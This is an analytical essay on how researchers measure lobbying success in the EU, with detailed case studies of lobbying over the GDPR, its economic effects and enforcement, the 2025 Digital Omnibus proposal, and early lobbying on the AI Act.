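The distance between a group's request and the final rule can mislead on its own. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, imagine one group that wants a level of 20, another that wants 50, and a final rule at 35. Both groups are 15 points from their goal. But if the level would have been 20 without a new rule, the group that wanted 20 has lost 15 points and the group that wanted 50 has gained 15. They therefore calculate

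success = |x − b| − |x − o|

where x is the group's ideal point, b is the baseline and o is the outcome. One of their cases is an EU limit on tyre noise. Car and tyre makers wanted to keep the existing limits, which scores 0, and environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all car tyres, which scores 100. The new limits ran from 70 to 74 decibels, depending on the tyre's width, and an official placed them at 75 on the scale. With a baseline of 0, the environmental groups gained 75 points and the manufacturers lost 75.

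Such a score measures success, which isn't the same as influence. Lawmakers may have intended to tighten the limits before any environmental group asked, and nobody can observe what they would have done without lobbying.

Other researchers look for a group's own words in official documents. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, used language models to match the position papers of 2,558 lobby groups with members' speeches and amendments from 2014 to 2019. They checked the matches against other signs of a link, such as retweets. The best version ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers warn that a match shows similar views but doesn't prove influence. Lobbyists also share wording with each other. Pagliari and Young, in *Exploring Information Exchange among Interest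 Groups*, used shared passages in comments to the Commission to trace who exchanges information with whom. A phrase in a final text may therefore have come from someone other than the group that submitted it. Comparing words also misses requests that officials granted in their own words and requests that lobbyists made only in conversation.

Researchers can instead ask the people involved, who may remember a decisive meeting that left no document. But participants don't always know whom they are dealing with. In *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups*, Marshall told a reader of Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) that a few apparent citizen groups had turned out to consist wholly or largely of big companies, and that in two cases the policymakers hadn't known. Another reader, who described having worked in lobbying, wrote that business lobbyists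 have no interest in advertising their successes and want regulators to feel that they have won.

Asking people who was influential can also confuse influence with visibility. In a master's thesis on the EU's media freedom law, Ghodsy (2025) combined preference attainment with an analysis of lobbyists' reputations and a reconstruction of the negotiations. Ghodsy found that money made lobbyists more visible but not more successful.

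### What happened to 129,153 comments

The Commission itself adopts many detailed regulations, including delegated and implementing acts, on matters such as which chemicals manufacturers may use and how much energy household appliances may consume. It publishes a draft, takes comments for four weeks and then adopts a final version, so researchers can compare its position before and after the comments. For *Does Access Mean Success?* (2024), Logeart collected 482 of these regulations from 2015 to 2023. The GDPR and the AI Act are not among them, because the Parliament and the Council adopted those laws.

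Of the 129,153 comments on the drafts, 119,593 came from citizens, 1,241 were anonymous, and 8,319 came from companies, campaign groups and other organisations. Logeart measured their success in two ways. The simpler method was to search for any run of five words, after removing common words and endings, that appeared both in a comment and in a passage that officials added, deleted or changed. For example, a trade association for makers of farm machinery sent the Commission edits to a draft on lighting products, and the final regulation changed exactly as it had asked. For the other method, Logeart used the language model GPT-4 to list the changes that matter for policy and the requests in each comment, then assess whether officials granted any of those requests.

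The organisations' comments succeeded 29% of the time when measured by shared wording and 13% of the time when judged by GPT-4. Both figures are imperfect measures of whether organisations got what they wanted. The wording method counts a comment as successful if a company quotes a sentence it likes and officials then delete that sentence. It also favours long comments. Doubling a comment's length multiplied its odds of success by about 2.3 on the wording measure, but only by about 1.2 on GPT-4's. GPT-4's measure counts a comment with ten requests as successful even if officials granted only one.

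| Who commented | Comments | Had met senior Commission figures | Success by shared wording | Success by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 2,835 | 27% | 28% | 12% |
| Business associations | 2,580 | 46% | 35% | 15% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 1,141 | 37% | 24% | 14% |
| Environmental organisations | 160 | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| Consumer organisations | 78 | 36% | 13% | 9% |

Business associations had the highest success rate measured by shared wording, and environmental organisations had the highest by GPT-4's measure, although they wrote only 160 comments. The totals differ more than the rates, with GPT-4 counting 735 successful comments from companies and business associations and 194 from the three kinds of campaign group in the table. Business could therefore account for most of the changes even if its comments were no more likely to succeed than those of campaigners. Logeart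 read a sample of the successful comments and found that many had won an exemption for the commenter's own sector. Others had won a delay, which in some cases gave companies up to ten years to meet an environmental rule.

Logeart mainly asked whether it helps to know the officials. The paper matches the comments with records of 39,098 meetings between interest groups and commissioners, their personal staff or the heads of the Commission's departments. Organisations that had held such meetings wrote longer comments and were more often based in the EU, and these differences, rather than the meetings, might explain their success. Logeart therefore compared them with organisations of the same type that had written similar comments but held no meetings.

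Logeart found that an organisation's access raised the odds of its comments succeeding by between 22% and 29%, depending on the measure and the matching method. Logeart summarises this as comments from organisations with access being 25% more likely to succeed, but a 25% increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. It would raise a 13% chance of success to about 16%, and a 29% chance to about 34%. One of the four estimates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

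A few meetings made no detectable difference:

| Earlier meetings with the Commission | Increase in the odds of success, compared with none |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1% (not significant) |
| 4 to 8 | 17% (not significant) |
| 9 to 26 | 52% |
| 27 to 311 | 49% |

The seniority of the officials also mattered. In separate estimates, access to the Commission's president, vice-presidents or foreign policy chief raised the odds by 63%, and access to commissioners' personal staff raised them by 26%.

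Meetings might help because lobbyists pass on useful facts, learn how the institution works or get to know particular people. Logeart used the change of Commission in December 2019 to try to separate these explanations. Organisations that had met Commission members who stayed on had 60% higher odds of success under the new Commission. Those that had met members who left had no detectable advantage, though they had the same chance to learn how the Commission works. Logeart concluded that personal connections matter more than information. The evidence is thin, because the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure runs from about 9% to 133%, and meetings held around the time of the comment showed no effect.

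The December 2024 draft called this evidence suggestive. According to Logeart's CV (2025), by October 2025 it was still a working paper but had a new subtitle and a firmer abstract, which described connections as the key driver of success. Another paper listed there, written with Bomare, found that organisations had more contact with the Commission after staff moved between the two, but the effect soon faded.

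The design misses lobbying that succeeded before the draft appeared. After publication, officials changed about 11% of the binding text in the average regulation and left 62 of the 482 drafts untouched. Suppose one company persuades officials to leave a costly test out of the draft, and another fails to get a similar test removed through a public comment. Only the second company's request is on record, so the study would count one failure and no success. The wording method could trace only about 11% of the text changed after publication to a comment. Officials may have made the other changes on their own initiative, or granted requests in different words.

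### When business loses

Dür and colleagues studied 70 legislative proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. They interviewed the officials responsible, who identified 112 disputed issues. For each issue, the officials placed the interest groups, the EU institutions and the final law on a scale from 0 to 100, and said where policy would have been if no law had passed. The data cover 1,043 lobbyists' positions, 651 of them from business. To check the officials' memories, the researchers compared 251 of these positions with what the groups had written at the time, and found close agreement.

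Compared with having no law, 65% of citizen groups gained more than five points and 12% lost more than five. Among business lobbyists, 39% gained and 44% lost. Business lobbyists still scored about 20 points lower than citizen groups after adjusting for differences such as expertise, media attention and distance from the Commission's position.

The researchers' explanation is that the EU had already removed most barriers to trade between its members, which business had wanted, and had moved on to protecting consumers, workers and the environment. The Commission gains authority when such laws pass, and usually has citizen groups and the Parliament on its side. It also rarely proposes a law it expects to fail. Of the 125 proposals it introduced in 2008 under the ordinary legislative procedure, only 8 had lapsed or been withdrawn when they checked. Business therefore spends much of its effort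 limiting its losses.

The choice of baseline makes business lobbyists' losses look larger. More than a third of them wanted exactly what would have happened without a law, so the best score they could get was zero. The main finding held when Dür and colleagues dropped everyone in that position, but a different baseline would have changed the results more. The median outcome across the issues was 50, the middle of the scale. The median position was 27 for business, 70 for the Commission and higher still for citizen groups, and the median result without a law was 0.

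| Baseline | Business lobbyist who wanted 27 | Citizen group that wanted more than 70 |
|---|---|---|
| No law (0) | gains 4 | gains 50 |
| The Commission's position (70) | gains 20 | loses 20 |

These medians come from many different issues, so the table illustrates the effect but doesn't describe an actual law. Dür and colleagues had a good reason to use the absence of a law as their baseline, since a company that must obey a new rule has lost something even if its lobbyists softened it. Before the GDPR was adopted, they used this reasoning to predict that it would be weaker than the Commission's proposal but still a defeat for business. The Commission's position is a better baseline for measuring how far lobbyists moved a text after its publication.

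### Why the findings differ

Studies of other stages have found that business does better. Bunea (2014) found that, on EU environmental policy, business organisations got significantly more of what they wanted than other groups did. An earlier study by Bunea, which Logeart cites, found the same in five environmental consultations, in which the Commission asks for views before it proposes a law. Groups that took a middle position or asked for no regulation were also more successful in those consultations. If officials often adopt middling requests, a text may end up in the middle because that position is safe.

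In *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), Klüver studied 56 issues and 2,696 interest groups, combining a computer analysis of what the groups wrote to the Commission with an online survey. A group's success depended on the combined information, citizen support and economic power of the coalition that wanted the same outcome. According to Dür and colleagues, Klüver found that it made no difference whether a group represented business. Dür and colleagues found that having more groups on its side didn't improve a group's chances. This is compatible with Klüver's result on coalitions if officials respond to what a coalition can offer them and not to the number of its members.

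Much of the disagreement about business influence probably comes from how much attention a rule attracts. Dür and colleagues chose nearly all their proposals from those mentioned by at least two of five leading newspapers and news services. Even within that sample, business scored 10 on average when interest groups broadly agreed and −9 when they were far apart. On the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied, it scored 8. Most of Logeart's regulations are highly technical, and few people follow them. About 90% of the comments concerned the 52 regulations from the departments for energy and financial services. Organisations therefore had little public competition on hundreds of other regulations, and quiet politics favours companies in those conditions.

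The type of act also matters. Business did about as well as citizen groups when the Parliament had only a limited role. Logeart's regulations don't go through the Parliament's usual process, so lobbyists deal mainly with Commission officials, and access to them matters more. In *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen answered critics with case studies of chemicals, financial rules and trade negotiations. They accepted that their earlier work had missed business successes on decisions that aren't laws.

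They rejected another criticism, that business had already won by keeping unwelcome proposals off the agenda. They reasonably argued that business had strongly opposed many of the proposals that did appear. But the 70 proposals studied include none that the Commission dropped, and three case studies can't settle how many it dropped. There is also evidence that the early stages matter. A group's success score fell by about 8 for every 10 points between its position and the Commission's. This may be because groups that influence the Commission early do better later, or because the Commission usually gets its way and some groups already agree with it.

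### Counting meetings and money

Figures on lobbying budgets and meetings are easier to collect than positions on 112 issues, but they measure effort and access, not results. Dür and colleagues found that business accounted for 56% of the organisations in the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of lobbyists, excluding professional lobbying firms. By Logeart's count, business also had more than half of the recorded meetings with senior Commission figures between 2014 and 2023. The median organisation that got a meeting had two, while four had more than 250 each: the employers' federation BusinessEurope, Google, Airbus and the European consumer organisation BEUC.

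Budgets are harder to interpret. The Register collects financial information from lobbyists, but Suresh and colleagues point out that most disclosure is voluntary, with little oversight, and that it is hard to tell which laws or members of the Parliament a lobbyist has targeted. A company that declares €5 million a year may have spent nearly all of it on one law or divided it among thirty. Spending may also rise when an industry expects to lose. Dür and colleagues argue that businesses lobby so much in Brussels because they want to limit the losses they face.

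### The same midpoint from different directions

Suppose again that industry wants a stringency of 20, campaigners want 90, and the final law is at 55. The Commission may have planned a law at 85, which industry lobbyists persuaded it to cut to 70 before publication and then persuaded governments to cut to 55. Or it may have planned a law at 30, which campaigners and the Parliament raised to 55. Industry moved the text by 30 points in the first case, and campaigners moved it by 25 in the second. In both, each side ends up 35 points from what it wanted and has the same reason to complain. Neither shift is enough by itself to tell whether 55 is the right level.

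Comparing only the published proposal with the final law would miss half of industry's effect, because the cut from 85 to 70 happened in private. The effects of lobbying from both sides can also cancel out in a score for overall stringency. If industry wins an exemption worth 15 points and campaigners win a new duty worth 15, the score stays the same, and only an article-by-article comparison would show both changes.

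## The GDPR: lobbying, complaints and results

The GDPR suits an article-by-article comparison. Activists published leaked lobbying papers while the Parliament was amending the draft, and researchers later checked those papers against each version of the text. The law has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists and regulators to measure some of its effects.

Christou and Rashid (2021), in *Interest Group Lobbying in the European Union*, studied the GDPR's "right to be forgotten", the right to have personal data deleted, and interviewed 15 people from interest groups and EU institutions. One of them applied the balance argument to EU laws, saying that "if a law makes everybody in Brussels unhappy, it is a good law". Christou and Rashid take this to mean that unhappiness on all sides shows the best possible compromise.

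### Copied amendments

Members of the European Parliament proposed 3,998 changes to the GDPR, according to *What drives the European Parliament?* (Moulonguet, 2016). Hildén's Helsinki doctoral thesis, *The Politics of Datafication* (2019), puts the total above 5,000. Privacy activists, including the Austrian Max Schrems, built a website called LobbyPlag to find out how many of these changes lobbyists had written. It compared the amendments word by word with 76 leaked lobbying papers.

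The *LobbyPlag brief* by Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, reports that lobbyists' wording appeared in the amendments of three British Conservative MEPs: 25% of those proposed by Malcolm Harbour, 24% of Sajjad Karim's and 23% of Giles Chichester's. One of the rules affected was in the Commission's draft, which said that a person's consent would not count where there was a significant imbalance of power between that person and the company. Amazon and eBay both sent MEPs a text that weakened this rule. Harbour proposed it word for word, and members of two other committees also proposed it.

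The activists also rated 3,159 amendments by their effect on privacy. They judged that 40% would weaken it, 30% would strengthen it and 30% would do neither. Although campaigners made these ratings, they follow party lines in a plausible way. In *David and Goliath* (2019), Ruohonen used LobbyPlag's data to show that the Greens, the social democrats and the left mostly proposed stricter rules, while the other parties mostly proposed looser ones.

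In *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, the independent policy analyst Monica Horten (2013) warned against reading too much into copied text. She pointed out that members had also proposed a striking number of amendments written by campaign groups. Many lobbyists are lawyers and may draft better than members do, so a member who already agrees with a group has good reason to borrow its words. Horten also objected that an automated list puts all companies in one camp, although they compete with each other and want different things. Showing what is wrong with an amendment requires working out what it would do and why the company wants it.

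Most of the copied text also disappeared from the Parliament's final position. Hildén used plagiarism software to compare that position with the leaked papers and found few long passages in common. Only one passage from the American Chamber of Commerce's paper was close enough to count as copying. The software could not detect deletions, so it would have missed any sentence that a lobbyist persuaded the Parliament to strike out. Even so, LobbyPlag's percentages describe what individual members asked for, and most of those requests were not adopted in the lobbyists' wording.

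### Who moved the text

The Commission held two public consultations before it drafted the law. By Hildén's count, companies and business associations sent 97 of the 167 replies to the first and 152 of the 288 to the second. The Commission's draft was nevertheless closer to what privacy groups wanted. The main exception was the wide powers the Commission gave itself to settle details later through delegated acts.

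The subjects companies lobbied on also changed as the law advanced. In *Shifting Battlegrounds*, Ocelík, Kolk and Irion (2025) analysed every lobbying document from two GDPR consultations, obtained through a freedom of information request. They used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts texts by the words that tend to occur together. Firms first tried to influence what the law would cover, and later engaged with the more specific interests of other groups. Because early and late complaints concern different things, adding them together gives a poor picture of what companies disliked.

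Researchers disagree about what made the Parliament's text so protective. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting the data of millions of people, partly through American technology companies. Hildén found that members of the Parliament had leaned towards business until then, and that the scandal helped those who wanted stronger rules. Kalyanpur and Newman (2019), in *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox*, argue that public attention weakens foreign companies in particular. Campaigners could cite Google's and Facebook's lobbying as a reason to distrust business objections, so a company's complaint can help the rule it attacks. In a shorter article, Kalyanpur and Newman add that European companies suffered by association.

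Moulonguet, who interviewed nine people involved, gives Snowden less credit. By June 2013 the Parliament's report was well advanced, and the law does not cover intelligence services. The interviewees could name only one provision that the scandal had changed, on data transfers outside the EU. Moulonguet attributes the content mainly to the Parliament's long record on privacy, to the civil liberties committee that led the work and to Jan Philipp Albrecht, its rapporteur. The two accounts are compatible if Albrecht's committee wrote a protective text and the scandal made it embarrassing to vote against it. The Parliament passed its position by 621 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions.

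The Council's negotiations left much less evidence. The campaign group Bits of Freedom used a freedom of information law to obtain the lobbying papers that the Dutch government had received. According to the group's *The lobby-tomy 2* (2016), only three of more than 150 papers clearly asked for more data protection. Two of the three came from Bits of Freedom and the other from the European consumer organisation BEUC. Although both sides argued publicly over the GDPR, almost all the papers sent to the Dutch government came from one side. The Netherlands was only one of 28 member states, and nobody has published the same count for the others.

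Hildén compared what groups had asked for with each version of the law:

| Request | Who made it | Commission | Parliament | Council | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties where the risk to people is lower | American Chamber of Commerce and other business groups | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Unambiguous" consent in place of explicit consent | Microsoft, American Chamber of Commerce | No | No | Yes | Yes |
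| A separate category for data under pseudonyms | American Chamber of Commerce, Yahoo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Privacy by default | Data protection authorities, BEUC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A say for employees in how employers use their data | Trade unions | No | Yes | No | No |

Pseudonymous data are records in which a code replaces the person's name. Companies wanted lighter duties for handling them, while privacy groups objected that the remaining details often reveal who the person is. Five members from two committees proposed a definition taken wholly or largely from the American Chamber's paper. The Parliament adopted the idea, but the trilogue negotiators dropped it.

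The final law was closer to the Council's text than to the Parliament's, but gave individuals slightly stronger rights. Businesses had softened the proposal but still faced more duties and much higher fines than under the 1995 directive, roughly as Dür and colleagues had predicted.

### More than two sides

*Choosing lobbying sides* (Atikcan and Chalmers, 2018) reports that finance and retail firms, which faced particular costs, had reason to lobby against the GDPR, and that a larger and more varied group of firms with more lobbying power was on the other side. An industry representative, however, described "a very solid consensus among industry actors" in an email to Moulonguet. Both accounts may be accurate, since firms that agree on a list of objections can still disagree about whether they want the law. A trade association also has good reason to present its members as united.

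Campaigners also disagreed with one another, for example over the right to be forgotten. BEUC supported the Commission's plan for a strong new right. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, and the American Center for Democracy and Technology wanted a narrower one. They feared that companies would delete lawful posts to avoid liability, and that private firms would decide what people could read. Facebook and eBay also wanted a narrower duty, for commercial reasons. Facebook argued that it would have to monitor people across the internet to comply.

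These groups got much of what they wanted. A company that has made someone's data public must take reasonable steps to tell others who hold it that the person wants it deleted, but it does not have to make sure they delete it. Industry lost on penalties, however. The Commission had proposed a maximum fine of 1% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the right to deletion, and the final law allows 4%. Christou and Rashid conclude that there were no clear winners and losers.

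Facebook and BEUC predictably disagreed about this article, but Facebook and EDRi both called the same duty excessive. Groups with opposed interests rarely agree by accident, so this agreement is more informative than the disagreement, and it gave lawmakers good reason to think the draft went too far on this point.

Business and civil society groups differed more clearly in resources than in opinions. Ruohonen compared organisations that had declared an interest in privacy in the EU's Transparency Register. The average business group had only slightly more money and staff than the average civil society group, but business groups had far more in total because there were many more of them. Ruohonen describes how consultants, law firms and industry groups kept lobbying after May 2018 by portraying the law as confusing and hard to follow. Some of them profited from the confusion they described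 by selling compliance advice.

### What the law cost

Economists have mostly studied the GDPR by comparing a market before and after May 2018, or European companies with similar ones elsewhere. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janßen and three colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the apps, and that developers then launched half as many new ones. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer successful apps. Chomanski and Lauwaert cite the study's estimate that consumer surplus falls by 32% in the long run.

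This estimate, the most alarming in the literature, covers what users gain from apps but leaves out the benefit of better privacy. If a developer closed an app to avoid explaining what it did with users' data, the closure counts purely as a loss. The estimate also depends heavily on timing, so any other change in the Play Store around May 2018 could look like an effect of the law.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention.

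Christian Peukert and colleagues found that Google gained market share while some of its advertising competitors lost it. Their explanation is that a company can control how data move between its own departments, but may be liable for what another company does with data it shares. A website therefore takes less risk by using one large supplier than several small ones.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States, and in a 2018 version of their study found 17.6% fewer deals in the EU after the GDPR took effect. This is a short-run estimate, and investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022) estimated that companies exposed to the GDPR lost 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Small technology companies lost almost twice as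 much profit as the average, while large technology companies were barely affected.

Using records from a large cloud-computing provider, Mert Demirer and three colleagues (2024) found that EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and processed 15% less, as if the GDPR had raised the price of data by 20%. Either side can use these figures. A company can point to the higher cost, while a campaigner can call the reduced storage a success, because the GDPR requires companies to collect no more data than they need. The study can't show how much of the missing data would have been useful.

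Business complaints about cost were therefore justified, especially those of small firms. The companies whose objections received most attention, such as Google and Facebook, seem to have lost least. Chomanski and Lauwaert take this as evidence that the industry partly captured the law. The smaller losses show that large companies had an advantage, as theories of incumbency predict, but not that they sought it. In the leaked papers, Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce asked for weaker duties and lower fines, which would have helped small rivals as well, so the large firms' gain looks more like a side effect of the law than something they lobbied for.

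### What people gained

Researchers have also measured some gains in privacy. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied an online travel company and found that it could observe 12.5% fewer consumers after the GDPR let people refuse tracking. Those who refused were better protected. The company could follow the remaining consumers for longer, and they became more valuable to advertisers, so it recovered part of its loss.

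*It may be a pain in the backside but…* (2021) reports interviews with 14 senior executives from six companies in Britain and Ireland, who said that the threat of fines had focused attention and made their businesses more aware of privacy. Executives have an obvious reason to describe their own companies as careful, and six companies is a very small sample.

The law has been less successful at helping people understand what happens to their data. It requires privacy policies to use clear language. Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024) studied a large sample of German policies and found that companies disclosed more after the GDPR, but their policies were no easier to read. An inspector can quickly check whether a policy names the purposes for which a company uses data, but has to judge whether its language is clear. Companies that expected scrutiny, and those whose regional authority had a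 larger budget, did more to make their policies readable.

Consent notices show the same weakness. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 pop-ups that ask visitors to popular British websites to accept tracking. Only 11.8% met minimal conditions that the researchers drew from EU law, such as making refusal as easy as acceptance. In an experiment, removing the refusal button from the first page raised the share of people who consented by more than 20 percentage points. Many people who agreed to tracking would evidently have refused if refusing had been easy.

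### Slow cases and large fines

Campaigners complain most about enforcement, especially in cross-border cases. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main EU office. That authority leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the others. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, decides. Many American technology companies have their main EU office in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads many of the most important cases.

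Two sets of complaints from the law's first day show how much this matters. On 25 May 2018 Schrems's organisation noyb and other groups complained that Google and Facebook were forcing users to consent. The French authority handled the complaint about Google because Google's Irish office did not then take the relevant decisions. It fined the company €50 million within eight months. The complaints about Facebook and Instagram went to Ireland, whose authority planned to accept that a user's contract with the company permitted personalised advertising. Other authorities objected, and the Board overruled Ireland. The Irish authority fined Meta, which owns both services, €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints.

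European authorities had imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper, and Ireland imposed more than half of that. Ireland was slow, and the other authorities had to push it, but it also issued the largest fine, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Noyb calculated from official statistics for 2018 to 2023 that only 1.3% of cases before the authorities led to a fine. Many complaints are minor or end when a company corrects a mistake, so this percentage alone can't show that enforcement is lax. The delays in cases against the largest companies are stronger evidence of that.

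The Commission evaluated the law in 2020 and 2024, and both times judged it a success that needed better enforcement and more help for small companies. Its 2024 report recorded more than 100,000 complaints a year, over 20,000 investigations that authorities had begun on their own initiative, and more than 6,680 fines. It also cited a survey in which 72% of Europeans had heard of the GDPR and 40% knew what it was. The Commission was assessing a law it had proposed, but its verdict was not simply flattering, since it also asked member states to give their authorities more money and staff.

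The EU has since tried to speed up cross-border cases with a separate regulation, published in December 2025. *The make-or-break moment for EU data protection*, an opinion piece by the data protection consultant Derumier, describes the agreed text before its final adoption. Authorities get up to 15 months to finish complex cases, with a possible 12-month extension. Noyb called one draft "the biggest legislative mess in a long time", and thirty civil society groups warned that it could dilute people's rights. Derumier agrees that each compromise between the institutions added a layer of procedure. Even so, a 27-month limit would have more than halved the time Ireland spent on the Facebook case.

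### Were both complaints right?

There is considerable evidence for both complaints. The GDPR was expensive, particularly for small companies, and authorities have enforced it slowly against some of the companies that hold the most data. Two findings suggest that the cause may be bad design, as with the 50-page reports on hiring software.

Every company in the German study had to publish a longer privacy policy, and readers gained little from it, but companies wrote more clearly where the authority had more money. Some of what companies spend on documents might therefore protect people better if governments spent it on inspectors. Similarly, each website pays to show consent pop-ups and each visitor has to click them away, when a single browser setting could tell every website what the visitor wants. That setting would work better than a stricter or looser pop-up.

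National governments added to the GDPR's design problems in ways neither side had asked for. Companies and the Commission wanted one set of rules for the whole EU, but Hildén found that the Council's many exceptions for member states left the law more fragmented than global companies had hoped. Differences between countries make the law more expensive to follow and harder to enforce jointly, which hurts both companies and the people whose data they hold. The Council also narrowed the right of privacy groups to complain without a mandate from the people affected, by letting each member state decide whether to allow it. Complaints from industry and campaigners draw attention away from governments, which shaped the final text more than either group did.

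The GDPR's defenders have a good case too. Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues, in *If it ain't broke, don't fix it?*, call it "overall a solid piece of legislation" in need of only minor improvements. Their article assumes this rather than establishing it, but its ten contributors show how the law could be repaired without loosening it. One of them, Arian Birth, would require companies to offer a less personalised version of a service to people who refuse unnecessary uses of their data. The EU already demands this of the largest platforms under its Digital Markets Act, and Birth argues that writing the same rule into the GDPR would give companies more legal certainty and users a real choice.

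Several of the costs also look smaller on inspection. Companies had to reorganise their records only once, and the studies that found the sharpest effects cover only the first months or years. Legislators intended some of the losses of data and vendors. The requirement to ask permission for tracking cookies comes from an older directive, though the GDPR raised the standard for valid consent. Nobody has put a value on the harm the law prevented, such as leaks of data that companies no longer keep, so a full comparison of costs and benefits isn't possible.

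On the present evidence, the GDPR's principles are defensible, and the strongest criticisms concern its paperwork, consent notices and system for cross-border cases. A better design could probably have cost less and protected people more in each of these areas. This judgement rests on the studies and the enforcement record rather than on the complaints, because campaigners and companies were making much the same complaints in 2013, before the law took effect.

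### The proposal to reopen the law

In May 2025 the Commission made its first proposal to change the GDPR. It would exempt most organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping certain records, up from the previous limit of 250. A second, much larger proposal followed on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The Commission presented both as simplification, partly in response to a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who had criticised the GDPR as complex and burdensome.

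The most disputed change concerns the definition of personal data. Information would no longer count as personal for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another company could do so. This reopens the old quarrel over pseudonyms, which business groups lost in the trilogue in 2015. The Omnibus would also:

- confirm that companies may train and run AI systems on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest", provided that people can object;
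- let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right to see their own data;
- require companies to report data breaches to the authorities only when the risk is high, and give them 96 hours instead of 72;
- make websites offer refusal of cookies in one click and respect automatic signals from the user's browser.

Before the Commission published the final text, 127 civil society groups and trade unions called a leaked draft "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Noyb objected that the new definition would let companies avoid the law by using pseudonyms, and that workers and journalists rely on access requests for purposes that companies might call abusive. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, welcomed the proposal but wanted the Commission to loosen the rules further. Campaigners called the proposal too weak and industry called it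 too strict, as both had said of the GDPR itself. If those complaints proved that the GDPR was well set in 2016, they would also prove that the looser version is well set.

The responses to individual changes are more useful. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, but supported the higher threshold and longer deadline for reporting breaches. Regulators who want strong privacy rules have little reason to give up reports they find valuable, so their support is good evidence that the current reporting duty produces too much paperwork.

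The browser signal would remove many of the pop-ups, and noyb helped develop a prototype in 2021. Advertising companies oppose the idea because many more people would probably refuse tracking if they had to do so only once. The Commission also exempted news publishers, which depend on advertising, from respecting the signal. Companies that profit from an old design can thus resist a new one even if it is cheaper and more protective. The Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on the GDPR changes, although they completed the companion amendment to the AI Act in July 2026.

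## The AI Act, 2018 to 2024: lobbying and the final text

The AI Act went through the same institutions as the GDPR, and documents released under freedom of information laws again show much of what companies asked for. Work began in 2018, when the Commission appointed a group of experts on AI. One of them, the ethics professor Thomas Metzinger, wanted to draw red lines around AI that people can no longer understand and control. Few took him seriously, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels. The Commission published a draft law in April 2021. The Council agreed its position in December 2022, and the Parliament followed in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal that December.

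Companies, campaigners and governments fought hardest over three parts of the law: the test for which systems are high-risk, the duties of companies that make general-purpose AI models, and police use of live facial recognition.

### What groups said they wanted in 2020

Before it drafted the law, the Commission asked for comments on its plans and received 1,216 responses between February and June 2020. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 of them, leaving out private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous respondents. Companies and business associations sent 201 of those.

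Respondents rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Tallberg and colleagues averaged the answers for each group.

| Group | Concern about AI | Importance of legal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
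| Campaign and consumer groups | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Trade unions, public authorities and others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than every other group and less keen on requirements, but they still rated the requirements as important. Technology companies wanted about as much regulation as other businesses. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger AI industries.

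On a scale from 0 to 100, these answers would put business at about 80 and campaigners at 93. Complaints from both sides are fairly good evidence that a rule is well set when the two sides almost agree, but the survey doesn't show that they did. The Commission asked whether a requirement for human oversight was important, not how much it should demand, so a company that wants a light duty and a union that wants a heavy one could both answer 5. The consultation also closed more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and none of the 12 questions dealt with general-purpose models or police cameras.

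### Who got meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered in 2023, up to 12 October. Companies and trade associations had 185 of them, which the group reports as 66%, compared with 56% from 2019 to 2022. Campaigners and other civil society groups had about one in ten. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI that year, of which 84 (86%) were with industry, including ten with Google, 12 were with civil society and one was with academics.

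The group wants to restrict technology companies' access to the EU institutions, but its figures come from official records that others can check. Those records omit meetings that members didn't register. Business had sent only 40% of the consultation responses that Tallberg and colleagues analysed. Anyone could respond to the consultation, but an official or politician has to agree to a meeting, so the difference suggests that business found it easier to get meetings. It may also have asked for them more often.

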